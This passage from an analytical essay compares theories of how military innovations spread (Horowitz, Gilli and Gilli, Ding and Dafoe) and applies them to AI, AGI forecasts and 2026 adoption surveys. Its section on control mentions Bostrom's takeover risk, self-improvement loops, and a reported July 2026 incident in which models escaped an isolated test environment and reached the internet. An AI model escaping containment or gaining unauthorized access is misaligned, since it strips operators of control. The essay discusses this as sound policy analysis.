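Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and found that it did not support adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They objected mainly to how he measured age. He had subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore had an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 and also lasted one year had an age of 1,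 although neither had existed long enough to grow rigid.

He had really measured when each group was founded, and that could be related to suicide bombing for a different reason. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those attacks and the war on terror that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start.

Horowitz answered that founding date was the right measure, because the theory distinguishes groups that formed before an innovation appeared from those that formed afterwards. Gilli and Gilli replied that this changed the explanation. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 saw the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas and so had more to imitate, whatever its internal structure. Horowitz ran new tests that accounted for when groups stopped operating, but these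 could not separate the effect of a group's flexibility from the effect of its wanting to use suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli's argument is stronger on this point.

They also questioned whether all 233 groups had the same reason to consider suicide bombing. If some had no use for it, their failure to adopt it doesn't show whether they had the capacity to. They proposed instead that groups turn to suicide attacks when the enemy's forces are too strong for ordinary methods. They roughly measured this strength by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles a country had per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more heavily mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the method. When they included that measure, the effect Horowitz had attributed to organization was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

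The measure is crude. Horowitz pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack police stations, bases and buses, which tanks do not make harder to hit, and that the data ended in 2001, before the worst decade of suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli replied that countries with well-protected patrols probably protect their buildings too. They also found that 64.5 percent of suicide attacks were against military and police targets and 12.2 percent against political ones, which are usually guarded. That supports their explanation for many attacks, though a group might need both a strong enemy and a flexible organization to adopt suicide bombing.

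Their test of size is less persuasive. They argued that large groups should be less flexible than small ones, and found that size either made no difference or made adoption more likely. Horowitz denied that his theory predicted anything about size. He also objected to their broad size bands, one of which put a group of 100 members together with a group of 1,000.

Gilli and Gilli did not reject the role of organization in general. They had found in other work that organizational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare, and they called Horowitz's book a cornerstone of the field. But the dispute removes much of the support that the theory drew from the case with by far the most possible adopters. The evidence on carriers still stands, although it comes from a few navies.

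### AI as an enabler

Horowitz built his theory for finished innovations such as carrier warfare, so he had to adapt it to AI in his 2018 article. He restricted the article to narrow AI, meaning systems that do a limited task, and left AGI aside. He wrote that no armed force had yet used AI in a way that would count as a military innovation.

He argued that AI is an enabler, not a weapon. A missile is built to hit a target, but AI, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, has uses in many other technologies. It can steer a drone or a tank without a human operator, and it can sort information, as in Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically. It might also help commanders plan and coordinate a battle.

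These uses require different amounts of organizational change. Project Maven threatened nobody's career, because no high-status group of officers had the job of watching the video. Large swarms of cheap drones could threaten careers in an air force led by fighter pilots. Horowitz gave the example of the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. The US Navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed aircraft, but it spent the money on a drone that refuels piloted jets.

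The financial cost depends on computing. A remotely piloted Reaper drone and one that flew itself would look the same from outside because they would differ only in software, which is easy to copy. But a developer needs a lot of hardware to train an advanced algorithm, and much less to run it afterward.

Horowitz did not know which of these facts would matter more, so he described two possible worlds. In the first, the AI that armed forces need is similar to the AI that companies sell. Companies everywhere have reason to develop or imitate it, and researchers publish much of their work. Google, for example, had released TensorFlow to the public in 2015. A country's lead would then be brief, and the gaps between countries, including the United States and China, could narrow. Horowitz compared this to the late nineteenth-century competition over steel and chemicals, which involved many countries,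 rather than to the space race between two governments. If everyone's systems were about equally good, countries might compete by building more of them.

In the second world, the most important military uses have no civilian equivalent. Few companies need an algorithm that manages a battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, needs extra protection against an enemy trying to deceive it. Armed forces would have to develop these systems themselves, often in secret, and rivals would find them hard to copy. High computing costs would also price out all but the richest states and companies. The first country to adopt such systems well would keep its lead for longer, and competition would be mainly among the United States, China and Russia.

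Some military AI may well spread slowly and some quickly. In either case, Horowitz expected that armed forces would need to recruit and promote people who understand algorithms, and that the leading power would be most likely to underrate this problem. He worried that the United States might repeat Britain's experience with the carrier. He also expected governments to rush in both cases, because they would fear falling behind a rival they could not catch if AI spread slowly, and would have to hurry to keep up if it spread quickly.

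Horowitz's argument that leads will be short depends on rivals being able to buy or imitate the technology. It would not apply to a company that kept its best system for internal use, as the fictional OpenBrain does with Agent-2. In that case, his reasoning about hard-to-copy technology points towards a longer lead.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe thought military scholars had not taken the comparison between AI and electricity seriously enough. They developed the comparison in a preprint, *Engines of Power* (2021), and then in a journal article, *Engines of power* (2023). Horowitz and others had mostly studied one weapon or method at a time, while Ding and Dafoe asked what happens when a general-purpose technology enters every part of an armed force at once. They called the result a general-purpose military transformation and identified three features of it.

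#### Many uses

Electricity affected armed forces through many uses, most of them undramatic, though people at the time expected a wonder weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun predicted an electrical weapon so terrible that it would bring world peace, and in 1911 an American magazine imagined invisible currents blowing up ammunition stores from a distance. Armed forces instead got searchlights to guard harbours at night, telephones, radio, and systems that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's big guns together. Horowitz's book also covers the dreadnought, a new type of battleship that depended on these electrical gun systems.

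Even experts can fail to foresee a technology's military value. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Nuclear fission is different, because its military use was essentially the bomb. Ding and Dafoe also excluded aircraft engines, which kept improving and changed warfare but did not spread to everything an army does.

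#### Stronger industry

Electricity also helped armed forces by letting the factories that supplied them turn out standard goods in huge numbers. Britain had 154 military aircraft at the start of the First World War, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe cited a study by the political scientist Michael Beckley of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, in which countries with more productive economies fought more effectively.

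#### Long delay

Armed forces, like factory owners, took decades to get the full benefit of new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio sets in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, which grew out of the same discovery, became important only in the Second World War.

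The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains did not want to lose their independence by receiving orders at sea. Horowitz would see this as a shortage of organizational capital.

One of the examples exaggerates the delay and is weaker evidence than radio. Ding and Dafoe trace the electric firing of guns from British warships in the 1870s to the electrically powered machine guns that the US Army used in Vietnam in the 1960s. These are different weapons with different purposes, so it is unclear whether the army was slow to adopt the navy's innovation or had a new one.

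### Why civilian industry matters

Most development of a general-purpose technology happens outside the armed forces because civilians have far more uses for it than soldiers do. Ding and Dafoe inferred that a military benefits most when it can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, which they called the industrial dependency hypothesis in the preprint.

The US Army's use of electricity depended on the civilian economy. Shortly before the First World War, the army had trouble keeping electricians because it paid a sergeant doing that work about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills. It had also built its coastal defences to run on direct current. As civilian power companies moved to alternating current, the separate system became expensive to maintain, so the army switched to alternating current.

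Horowitz's two requirements apply to one innovation at a time. A navy might have the money and flexibility to adopt searchlights but not radio. Civilian industry affects the adoption of all the electrical innovations, because the same engineers and suppliers are useful for each. This is close to Ding's argument about ordinary engineers.

#### Britain and Russia

To test the hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain and Russia around the First World War. Both were great powers, but Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Britain developed effective military radio and electric fire control. Some historians regard its interception of German messages at sea as the biggest single factor in defeating German submarines.

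Russia's weakness showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, when the Germans captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse code machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could listen to their marching orders.

The Russian armed forces invested in electricity by training scientists, subsidizing domestic companies and paying for research. Their electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904, against Japan, Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But the country had no leading electrical company, and its engineers relied on foreign suppliers for important parts. When war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

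Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces might have been badly run. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which arrived in the same period and also changed warfare but were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or a backward military culture explained Russia's lag in electricity, it should have lagged about as badly in submarines.

Russian shipyards were weak, but a submarine force needed only a small group of people with particular skills, which Russia had. Russia entered the First World War with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. In 1912 it had launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. During the war, its submarines sank or captured 25 ships in the Black Sea.

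#### What one case can show

Ding and Dafoe acknowledged the limits of a single case. With only two countries and two technologies, many other explanations are possible, and Russia's defeat at Tannenberg was also partly due to its generals.

Their submarine figures make Russia look closer to Britain than it was. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's newest class sank eight in 1916–17, but Britain had sent only a few of its submarines there.

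Submarines were also not a clean contrast with electricity, because they ran on electric motors under water and Russia depended on Germany for the engines. That dependence should have pulled Russia's submarines down towards the level of its communications. Russia still lagged less in submarines than in communications, which favours the hypothesis. The case gives reasonable support to the idea that civilian industry matters, but a second example, such as computers in the Cold War, would make it much stronger.

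### Will AI narrow the gaps between armed forces?

Ding and Dafoe presented their argument as a reply to Drezner and Horowitz. Drezner had written that general-purpose technologies narrow the gaps between countries more than prestige projects such as space programmes do, and Horowitz had described commercial AI narrowing military gaps. Ding and Dafoe expect the military gaps to persist if the countries with the strongest forces also have the strongest civilian AI industries and good connections between the two.

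The disagreement with Horowitz is smaller than this suggests. Ding and Dafoe noted in the preprint that narrowing was only one of his scenarios and that he had also discussed computing costs and purely military AI. Horowitz thinks how armed forces use a technology matters more than whether they have it.

Part of the dispute is over what it means to adopt AI. Ding and Dafoe do not count an army that buys one dynamo as having adopted electricity. An army could download an image-recognition program within a day and still take many years to use AI in its supply system, maintenance, intelligence work and planning. Gaps between militaries might therefore close quickly for that program but persist for the use of AI across the whole force. Ding and Dafoe accept that different uses of AI will need different amounts of adoption capacity, so their theory can accommodate Horowitz's.

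Horowitz differs from Ding and Dafoe on the leading power's prospects. He argues that a leader's success makes it rigid, so the United States should worry about a rival that reorganizes faster. Ding and Dafoe put more weight on the leader's engineers and companies. They cited assessments that Russia's civilian AI sector is very small and that China's armed forces have had weak links to its civilian information technology industry. The United States has both the industry that Ding and Dafoe consider important and the entrenched officers that Horowitz warns about.

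Small, rich countries would be a useful test. Horowitz thought that AI would attract states such as Australia, Singapore and Israel, which have plenty of money but few potential soldiers. If several of them matched much larger powers across most military uses of AI, that would support his levelling scenario. If they excelled at a few systems and bought the rest, as Russia did with electrical equipment, that would favour Ding and Dafoe.

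### When would the effects arrive?

Writers on AI and security had commonly expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years. Ding and Dafoe thought these writers were confusing fast technical progress with fast adoption by armed forces. The present wave of AI began with breakthroughs in deep learning in the early 2010s, and they estimated that its gestation period could last until around the 2050s if it followed electricity's timeline.

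That date depends on which part of electricity's history is used for comparison. American factories made their big gains from electricity in the 1920s, about four decades after the first major inventions, and the same lag from the early 2010s gives the 2050s. But Ding and Dafoe date the military transformation to the Second World War, more than seventy years after the dynamo of 1866. A lag that long would put AI's military transformation in the 2080s. The estimate is better read as a reason not to expect everything soon than as a forecast of a particular decade.

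Ding and Dafoe gave three reasons why it could be wrong. First, some AI systems have autonomy, which electricity lacks. They did not work out what follows from this, but it again raises the possibility that AI could do some of the reorganizing itself. Second, they cited evidence from Crafts that general-purpose technologies have been taking less time to raise productivity. Third, military competition has changed since the nineteenth century.

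They added that any prediction of AI's final military effects deserves deep scepticism, since even the best observers of electricity failed to predict its effects. The same doubt applies to the date they gave.

A technology that takes decades to spread through armed forces can also have important effects early on. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. Most armed forces were still decades from full electrification, but one small group had already affected the outcome of a world war by using one application of electricity well. Aschenbrenner's argument about hacking depends on an early effect of this kind, and the average pace of military adoption does not rule one out.

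## What do diffusion scholars say about AGI and loss of control?

Ding and Horowitz built their theories from cases such as electric motors and aircraft carriers, which cannot act against the people who use them. Both have since written or spoken about AGI, as have a few others who study how armies and companies adopt technology. In some statements, these scholars set AGI aside. In others, they doubt that it is coming soon or argue that even a transformative AI would have to spread the way other technologies do. A few of their statements are about control itself.

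A theorist's opinions don't always follow from the theory. Horowitz may have good reasons to doubt that AGI is near, but if those reasons have nothing to do with adoption, a reader can accept his theory of adoption without sharing that doubt.

### Leaving AGI outside the study

Horowitz explained in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* why he limited his analysis to narrow AI. He placed AI systems on a scale from AlphaGo, which could beat the best human players of the board game Go and do nothing else, to a superintelligent general AI. He cited Bostrom for the risk that such a superintelligent system might take over the world and even eliminate humans as "an inadvertent consequence of its programming".

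He thought narrow systems were the most likely to affect armed forces over the following two decades. Experts also disagreed about whether an AI that could outpace people was fairly near or hundreds of years away. He cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049.

This was a sensible limit for his theory, which needs cases in which several armed forces had the chance to adopt the same thing. No such cases exist for AGI. He summarized Bostrom's worry fairly in one sentence and did not dispute it, so the article is not evidence against loss of control.

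AI systems have also become more general since 2018. A program that played Go could not write a letter, but people now use a single model to draft letters, write software and summarize reports. Horowitz's forecast for 2026 covered the adoption of general as well as specialized models, so some of the systems he now studies are no longer at the narrow end of his scale. He has also been involved in work on AGI, as a series editor of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), which appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection on how states might compete over AGI.

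Ding has been more explicit about the limits of his approach. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar, he said that the main objection to his work from people in Washington was fast takeoff, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one country has "an army of a hundred million programmers" to carry out cyberattacks. He agreed that this scenario was very different from his own picture, and he did not call it wrong.

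He attributed the difference to method. He likens AI to earlier general-purpose technologies and looks at how countries competed over those, while people close to the leading AI companies reason from what they see the latest systems do. Forecasters call his approach the outside view and the other the inside view.

Someone planning a new kitchen takes the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took, and the inside view by adding up the days for each job. The outside view is usually the better guide, because people forget to allow for delays, but it is a poor guide when the new case is very different from the past ones. Proponents of the AGI-centered view think AI is such a case, and Ding's historical cases cannot show whether they are right. Ding said he wanted a better mix of the two perspectives in the debate.

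### Doubting that AGI is near

Horowitz took a firmer position in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), a Foreign Affairs article written with Lauren Kahn, who also studies military uses of AI. They described AGI as AI that can match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things. They thought it unlikely that superintelligence was imminent and said AI might improve step by step forever.

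One of their arguments is that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning an AGI race. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a short commentary published two months earlier, also called AGI an arbitrary term. This is a good objection to a government programme that targets AGI, but a weaker reason to think that very powerful AI is far away, because AI could become very powerful even if people never agree on what counts as AGI.

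Their other evidence was the state of the technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 by posting a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. The model turned out to be a normal improvement, in their view, and Altman soon said that AGI was "not a useful concept". They argued that the best language models still had many of the problems they had in 2022:

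- shallow reasoning
- brittle generalization, meaning that a model fails on problems slightly unlike the ones it learned from
- no long-term memory
- no real metacognition, such as knowing when it is unsure, or continual learning, which is learning from experience after training ends
- hallucinations, or made-up facts

This list became dated quickly. In January 2026, six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, including Horowitz, Chris McGuire and Duffy, published their expectations for the year in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. McGuire thought an "AI takeoff" might be starting. The article reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could complete, about half the time, software tasks that took human experts nearly five hours. Two years earlier, the equivalent figure was two minutes. Task length had grown about 150 times during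 much of the period in which Horowitz and Kahn saw the same problems persisting.

McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies that found the abilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, five-hour tasks would become forty-hour tasks, a full working week, in a year. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

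A model that can plan, write and correct a program for that long is not reasoning shallowly, at least about software. Task length is weaker evidence about the rest of the list. A model that succeeds half the time may still be brittle. It could also work on one project for a day and remember none of it when it starts the next, so completing long tasks does not prove that a model has long-term memory or learns continually. Hallucinations were still a problem in late 2026.

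Horowitz made a more limited claim in his own entry in the January collection, that superintelligence was unlikely to appear in 2026. He rejected predictions both that it was imminent and that AI was a bubble about to burst. His later pieces that year for the Council on Foreign Relations were about policy and use. He wrote one with Kahn in February on how military adoption was outpacing international cooperation, and one with Vinh Nguyen in June on President Trump's national security memo on AI.

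In September 2026, Martin explained in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* how incidents and researchers' warnings had made self-improving AI a central public issue. This public alarm means that the idea Horowitz and Kahn had called a delusion a year earlier had spread well beyond its enthusiasts, though it does not prove that AGI is close.

#### Lindsay's stronger claim

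Lindsay put the chance of AGI at about zero. He defines AGI strictly, as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas of thought, and he accepts that machines will beat people at many particular tasks, as they have at chess and Go.

Lindsay takes his reason from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models, which cannot commit themselves to anything in a shared social world. He applies this to the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data. In his view, only the judgment that guides the cycle still has to come from people.

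Even if Lindsay is right about judgment, his definition of AGI excludes systems that could matter a great deal. An AI that was better than any person at AI research, hacking and weapons design but hopeless at diplomacy would not qualify. But the self-improvement loop in *AI 2027* begins with skill at AI research alone, so the chance of such a loop could be much higher than the chance of AGI in his sense, which could be close to zero.

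Lindsay also argues that AI companies and defence contractors have reasons to exaggerate, because the companies want investment and the contractors benefit from fear of a Chinese victory. He compares this to cybersecurity, where experts talked up catastrophic attacks although spying was much more common. These incentives are a good reason to check the companies' figures, but they do not show that the figures are wrong.

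#### Do these doubts come from the theories?

Neither theory predicts what AI will be able to do. Diffusion theory explains what happens after a technology exists, and adoption-capacity theory applies from an innovation's demonstration point onwards. Applied in 1938, Horowitz's method could have indicated which countries could afford a nuclear bomb if somebody built one, but not whether a bomb was physically possible.

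Horowitz and Kahn come closest to basing their doubts about AGI's arrival on history when they say that AI will probably advance step by step, as other general-purpose technologies have. But the definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't limit how quickly it improves. History is much better evidence that people take a long time to make full use of a technology than that the technology itself must improve slowly. Doubts about AGI's arrival therefore need technical evidence, and an AI researcher who knows neither theory may be a better judge of this question than Ding or Horowitz.

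### Arguing that even transformative AI must spread

Horowitz and Kahn argued that even if AI did prove transformative, its effects would still be "mediated by adoption and diffusion processes", like those of almost every invention. Electricity, for example, took many years to reach most homes. Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, Volta's battery followed in 1799, and Tesla's work on alternating current came almost ninety years later, but most homes did not get power outlets until many years after that. Thousands of people and companies contributed, and none captured the world market or stopped the others from inventing.

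Their other example is the modern combustion engine, which Nikolaus Otto invented in Germany in 1876. But the most prominent early car company was Ford, an American firm that dominated because of better production methods rather than better engines. Ding found the same pattern in chemistry.

This argument does follow from the theories. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that Washington should train its officials to use AI, modernize its data systems, and spend billions of dollars buying AI tools, especially for the Pentagon.

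The dates are less convincing. If we date electricity from Franklin, more than a century passed before anyone could buy electric power. Measured the same way, AI began in the 1950s at the latest, and most of the delay may already have passed. For a forecast, the relevant delay starts with the first useful product, so Edison's 1882 power station is a better starting point than Franklin's experiments.

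Horowitz and Kahn also cited business surveys in which 88 percent of companies' AI pilots never reached production. The research firm Gartner expected that by 2027 companies would scrap 40 percent of their projects with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves. Companies had trouble connecting AI to their existing systems or had chosen the wrong problem for it. These figures describe ordinary companies that buy AI, but AI developers also use it, and they started much sooner.

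Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the month the article appeared that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models, McGuire and colleagues reported. In December the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said Claude had written all of his updates to it that month.

Adoption-capacity theory can explain the difference. An AI developer does not have to buy its own model, and its staff work with software all day. It is also unlikely to have a powerful group whose status depends on keeping AI out, as fighter pilots might in an air force. The theory would therefore predict quick adoption in AI research, the only place the self-improvement loop requires it. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that every effect of AI depends on adoption, but adoption need not slow self-improvement much.

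Ding's answer on The New Bazaar has the same gap. He said it was reasonable to think that AI might be different because it can help build better AI, but he still expected it to take several decades to significantly affect the economy. People would have to deploy the systems, watch over them and reorganize their work, and "actual commercialization" would be messier than the theory of rapid self-improvement suggests. That is probably true of commercialization, but a company can use one model to help improve the next without selling either first.

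He also said that with AI agents, adoption might become mostly a matter of communicating well with the system, and the useful skills might come from the humanities as well as engineering. That could shorten the delay before AI is adopted outside the laboratory. He still concentrates on engineers because engineering disciplines turn good practice into standard methods that others can follow. But if clear instructions to an agent were enough, AI might be the special case that Wei and Solingen asked about.

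Scholars who agree that adoption is decisive can still disagree about who is adopting fastest. Horowitz and Kahn think China may already be ahead of the United States in using robots, and they note that its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027. Ding thinks China's weakness is that it spreads technology badly. Both could be right, since robots are only one technology, but a government could not tell from the theory alone which country is ahead.

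The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that also compares AI to electricity. Unlike Ding and Horowitz, they apply the argument at length to the question of control.

### Writing about control itself

Horowitz and Kahn mention the fear of losing control mainly as a sign of how fixated Washington has become on AGI. They quote Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who said in June 2025 that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face". Their only answer to Tokuda is that superintelligence is probably not close, so they give no reason to worry less if it is.

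Some of their recommendations relate to safety. They want the government to support university researchers who work on AI safety, among other things, and to teach public employees about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate an AI system is. A tax office whose staff accept every decision an AI makes has lost some control over its decisions, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

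They also say that some of the best policies for adopting AI today will make more advanced systems arrive sooner. They mean this to reassure readers who care about winning an AGI race, but it gives readers who fear loss of control more reason to worry, because the same policies would leave less time to solve the safety problem.

Lindsay is the only one of these scholars to dismiss the worry outright. He says that the "AGI" he fears is "Arrogance, Grift, and Ignorance" and not "uncontrollable superintelligence". He dismisses the worry because he believes AGI is practically impossible, on the grounds that computers don't give a damn about anything. That reason does little to answer the worry. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it does not care about the people in its way, and a computer that cares about nothing but is very good at reaching whatever target its training gave it fits that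 description quite well. Lindsay would have to show that machines without human commitments cannot be effective, and automated weapons, which he agrees can already act quickly and lethally, suggest that they can.

Operators have also lost control of systems well short of superintelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS called the incident a warning shot. Lindsay could fairly reply that this was an ordinary failure of security and management, but OpenAI still lost control of the models, and a more capable system could do more damage after the same mistake.

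Several of the problems he calls normal resemble the slower kind of loss of control, in which people hand over too much to AI. He worries that officers and policymakers will depend on AI so much that they can no longer read and think critically for themselves, and that armed forces will become bafflingly complex as they adapt to it. He sees these as the real dangers and thinks talk of superintelligence hides them.

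Ding treats AI safety as a real problem. On The New Bazaar, he said he had become more optimistic about America's economic future but more pessimistic about its policy, because he thought recent administrations had misunderstood what effective competition looks like. He argued that a government preoccupied with keeping breakthroughs from China cannot properly address AI safety or accidents involving powerful AI systems, problems that might require much more cooperation.

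Part of this follows from Ding's theory. If no country can monopolize AI, the United States gives up little by sharing safety methods with China, and it has less reason to cut corners to stay ahead. But the theory does not establish how likely accidents are or how bad they could be, so Ding evidently takes his view of the risk from elsewhere. "Accidents" could also mean anything from a faulty medical program to a system that nobody can shut down.

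Jeffrey Ding is familiar with the more extreme possibilities. While he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, he gave an interview for a podcast about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The Future of Life Institute released it as *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*. He returned to the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2025 for *Inside China's AI Strategy*, where the topics included Chinese attitudes to AI safety.

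On The New Bazaar he also described a long-running argument over whether technology shapes politics or people shape technology for their own purposes. He takes a middle position, that technologies follow regular patterns and societies adapt to them. In this argument only people make choices, and technology at most limits those choices, so an AI system that pursued its own goals would not fit either side.

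One of Ding's reasons for expecting slow diffusion also depends on how careful people are. He thinks companies will need staff to monitor AI systems, which takes time and money. A company under pressure from its competitors could save both by monitoring less. AI would then spread faster than he expects, and fewer people would be able to notice when it did something wrong.

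## Is AI spreading as slowly as the theories predict?

If Ding's and Horowitz's theories are right about AI, surveys should find a long delay between the arrival of capable AI and a large effect on the economy. They should also find that some industries adopt AI well before others, and that organizations that rearrange their work around it gain far more than those that merely buy it.

ChatGPT had been available for four years in November 2026, and so far all three expectations hold. But people have started using AI much faster than they started using personal computers, and AI may be able to do some of the work needed to adopt it.

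### How many businesses and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau runs the largest survey, which now asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. The first figure, from September 2023, was 3.7 percent, and by late 2025 it was about 10 percent. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods and services. When it widened the question in November 2025, the figure jumped to about 18 percent. The newest figure is 25 percent, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

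The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, when it began using the term "Super Intelligence" in its question because a presidential order had told federal agencies to call AI that. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the answers. AI use grew quickly even while the wording stayed the same, rising from about 30 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees in February 2026 to about 41 percent in early October.

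Under the Census question, even a bakery that asks a chatbot to write a single advertisement counts as an AI user for those two weeks. The survey also counts every business equally, and most are tiny. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works on the survey, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that half of American firms have fewer than five employees.

This explains much of the disagreement between surveys. In a town with nine shops of five people each and a hospital that employs 455, if only the hospital uses AI, 10 percent of employers use it but 91 percent of workers have an employer that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two such estimates for late 2025, which were 18 percent of firms in the Census survey and 78 percent in a survey of executives that gave large employers more weight. Haltiwanger found rates of 50 to 70 percent in the Census data for large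 firms in the industries that use AI most.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about one in ten of the businesses the bureau contacted answered its detailed AI questions, though this still produced about 117,000 replies. Businesses that didn't reply may use AI more or less than those that did.

The polling company Gallup asks workers instead. Its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 16 percent daily. So the half of the workforce described in headlines as using AI includes people who open a chatbot every few months.

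The share of work hours that involve AI is a better measure of its spread than the share of workers who use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports tracker figures showing that 45.2 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it was involved in only 6.3 percent of all work hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

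Uptake differs by industry. In Gallup's August survey, 44 percent of technology workers used AI daily, as did 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. In the other seven industries, the share ranged from 8 to 17 percent. Haltiwanger listed restaurants, hotels, retail, transport and warehousing among the industries that lag. He concluded that AI had taken off in some important parts of the economy but was not yet everywhere, as he would expect of a general-purpose technology.

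These differences fit the theories, but they are weak evidence for them because almost every technology spreads unevenly. Ding would point out that the leading industries employ many people with technical skills. But those industries also work mostly with text, numbers and code, which current AI handles best, so they might lead even if every industry had equally good engineers.

### Is AI spreading faster than electricity and computers did?

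Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product. They found that Americans had taken up generative AI at work faster than they had the personal computer, and that the gap was wider with home use included. The table combines the Harvard Gazette (2024) figures on computers and the internet with David's figures on electric motors.

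| Technology | Time since starting point | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 years | US public | 20% |
| Internet | 2 years | US public | 20% |
| Generative AI | Just under 2 years (August 2024) | US adults aged 18–64 | Nearly 40% |
| Generative AI | 3.5 years (May 2026) | US work hours | 6.3% |
| Electric motors | 17 years (1899) | Horsepower in US manufacturing | Under 5% |
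| Electric motors | 37 years (1919) | Horsepower in US manufacturing | 55% |

The figures for electric motors measure their share of the work done, so the fairest comparison is with AI's share of work hours. If we count from Edison's power station in 1882 for motors and from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for AI, AI has reached the same share in about a fifth of the time.

The result depends heavily on those starting dates. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Counting from then, AI is about 14 years old and has spread only a little faster than electric motors. The measures also differ, because David counted only the work that motors did, while a person who uses AI for an hour still does much of that hour's work.

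AI also reached people quickly partly because computers and the internet had already spread. Early adopters of the personal computer had to buy a machine, but people could use the basic version of ChatGPT for free on a phone or laptop they already owned. This advantage is little evidence of how quickly anyone will reorganize around AI.

### Have organizations changed to suit it?

In May 2026, only 14 percent of employees whose organizations had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there, according to Gallup. That figure excludes those who merely agreed. But 65 percent of the same group thought AI had improved their productivity. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration.

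The consulting firm McKinsey found a similar gap between individuals and companies in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. More than a third of them worked at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten worked for an organization that regularly used AI in some part of its business, and eight in ten thought AI had made them more productive. But only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier.

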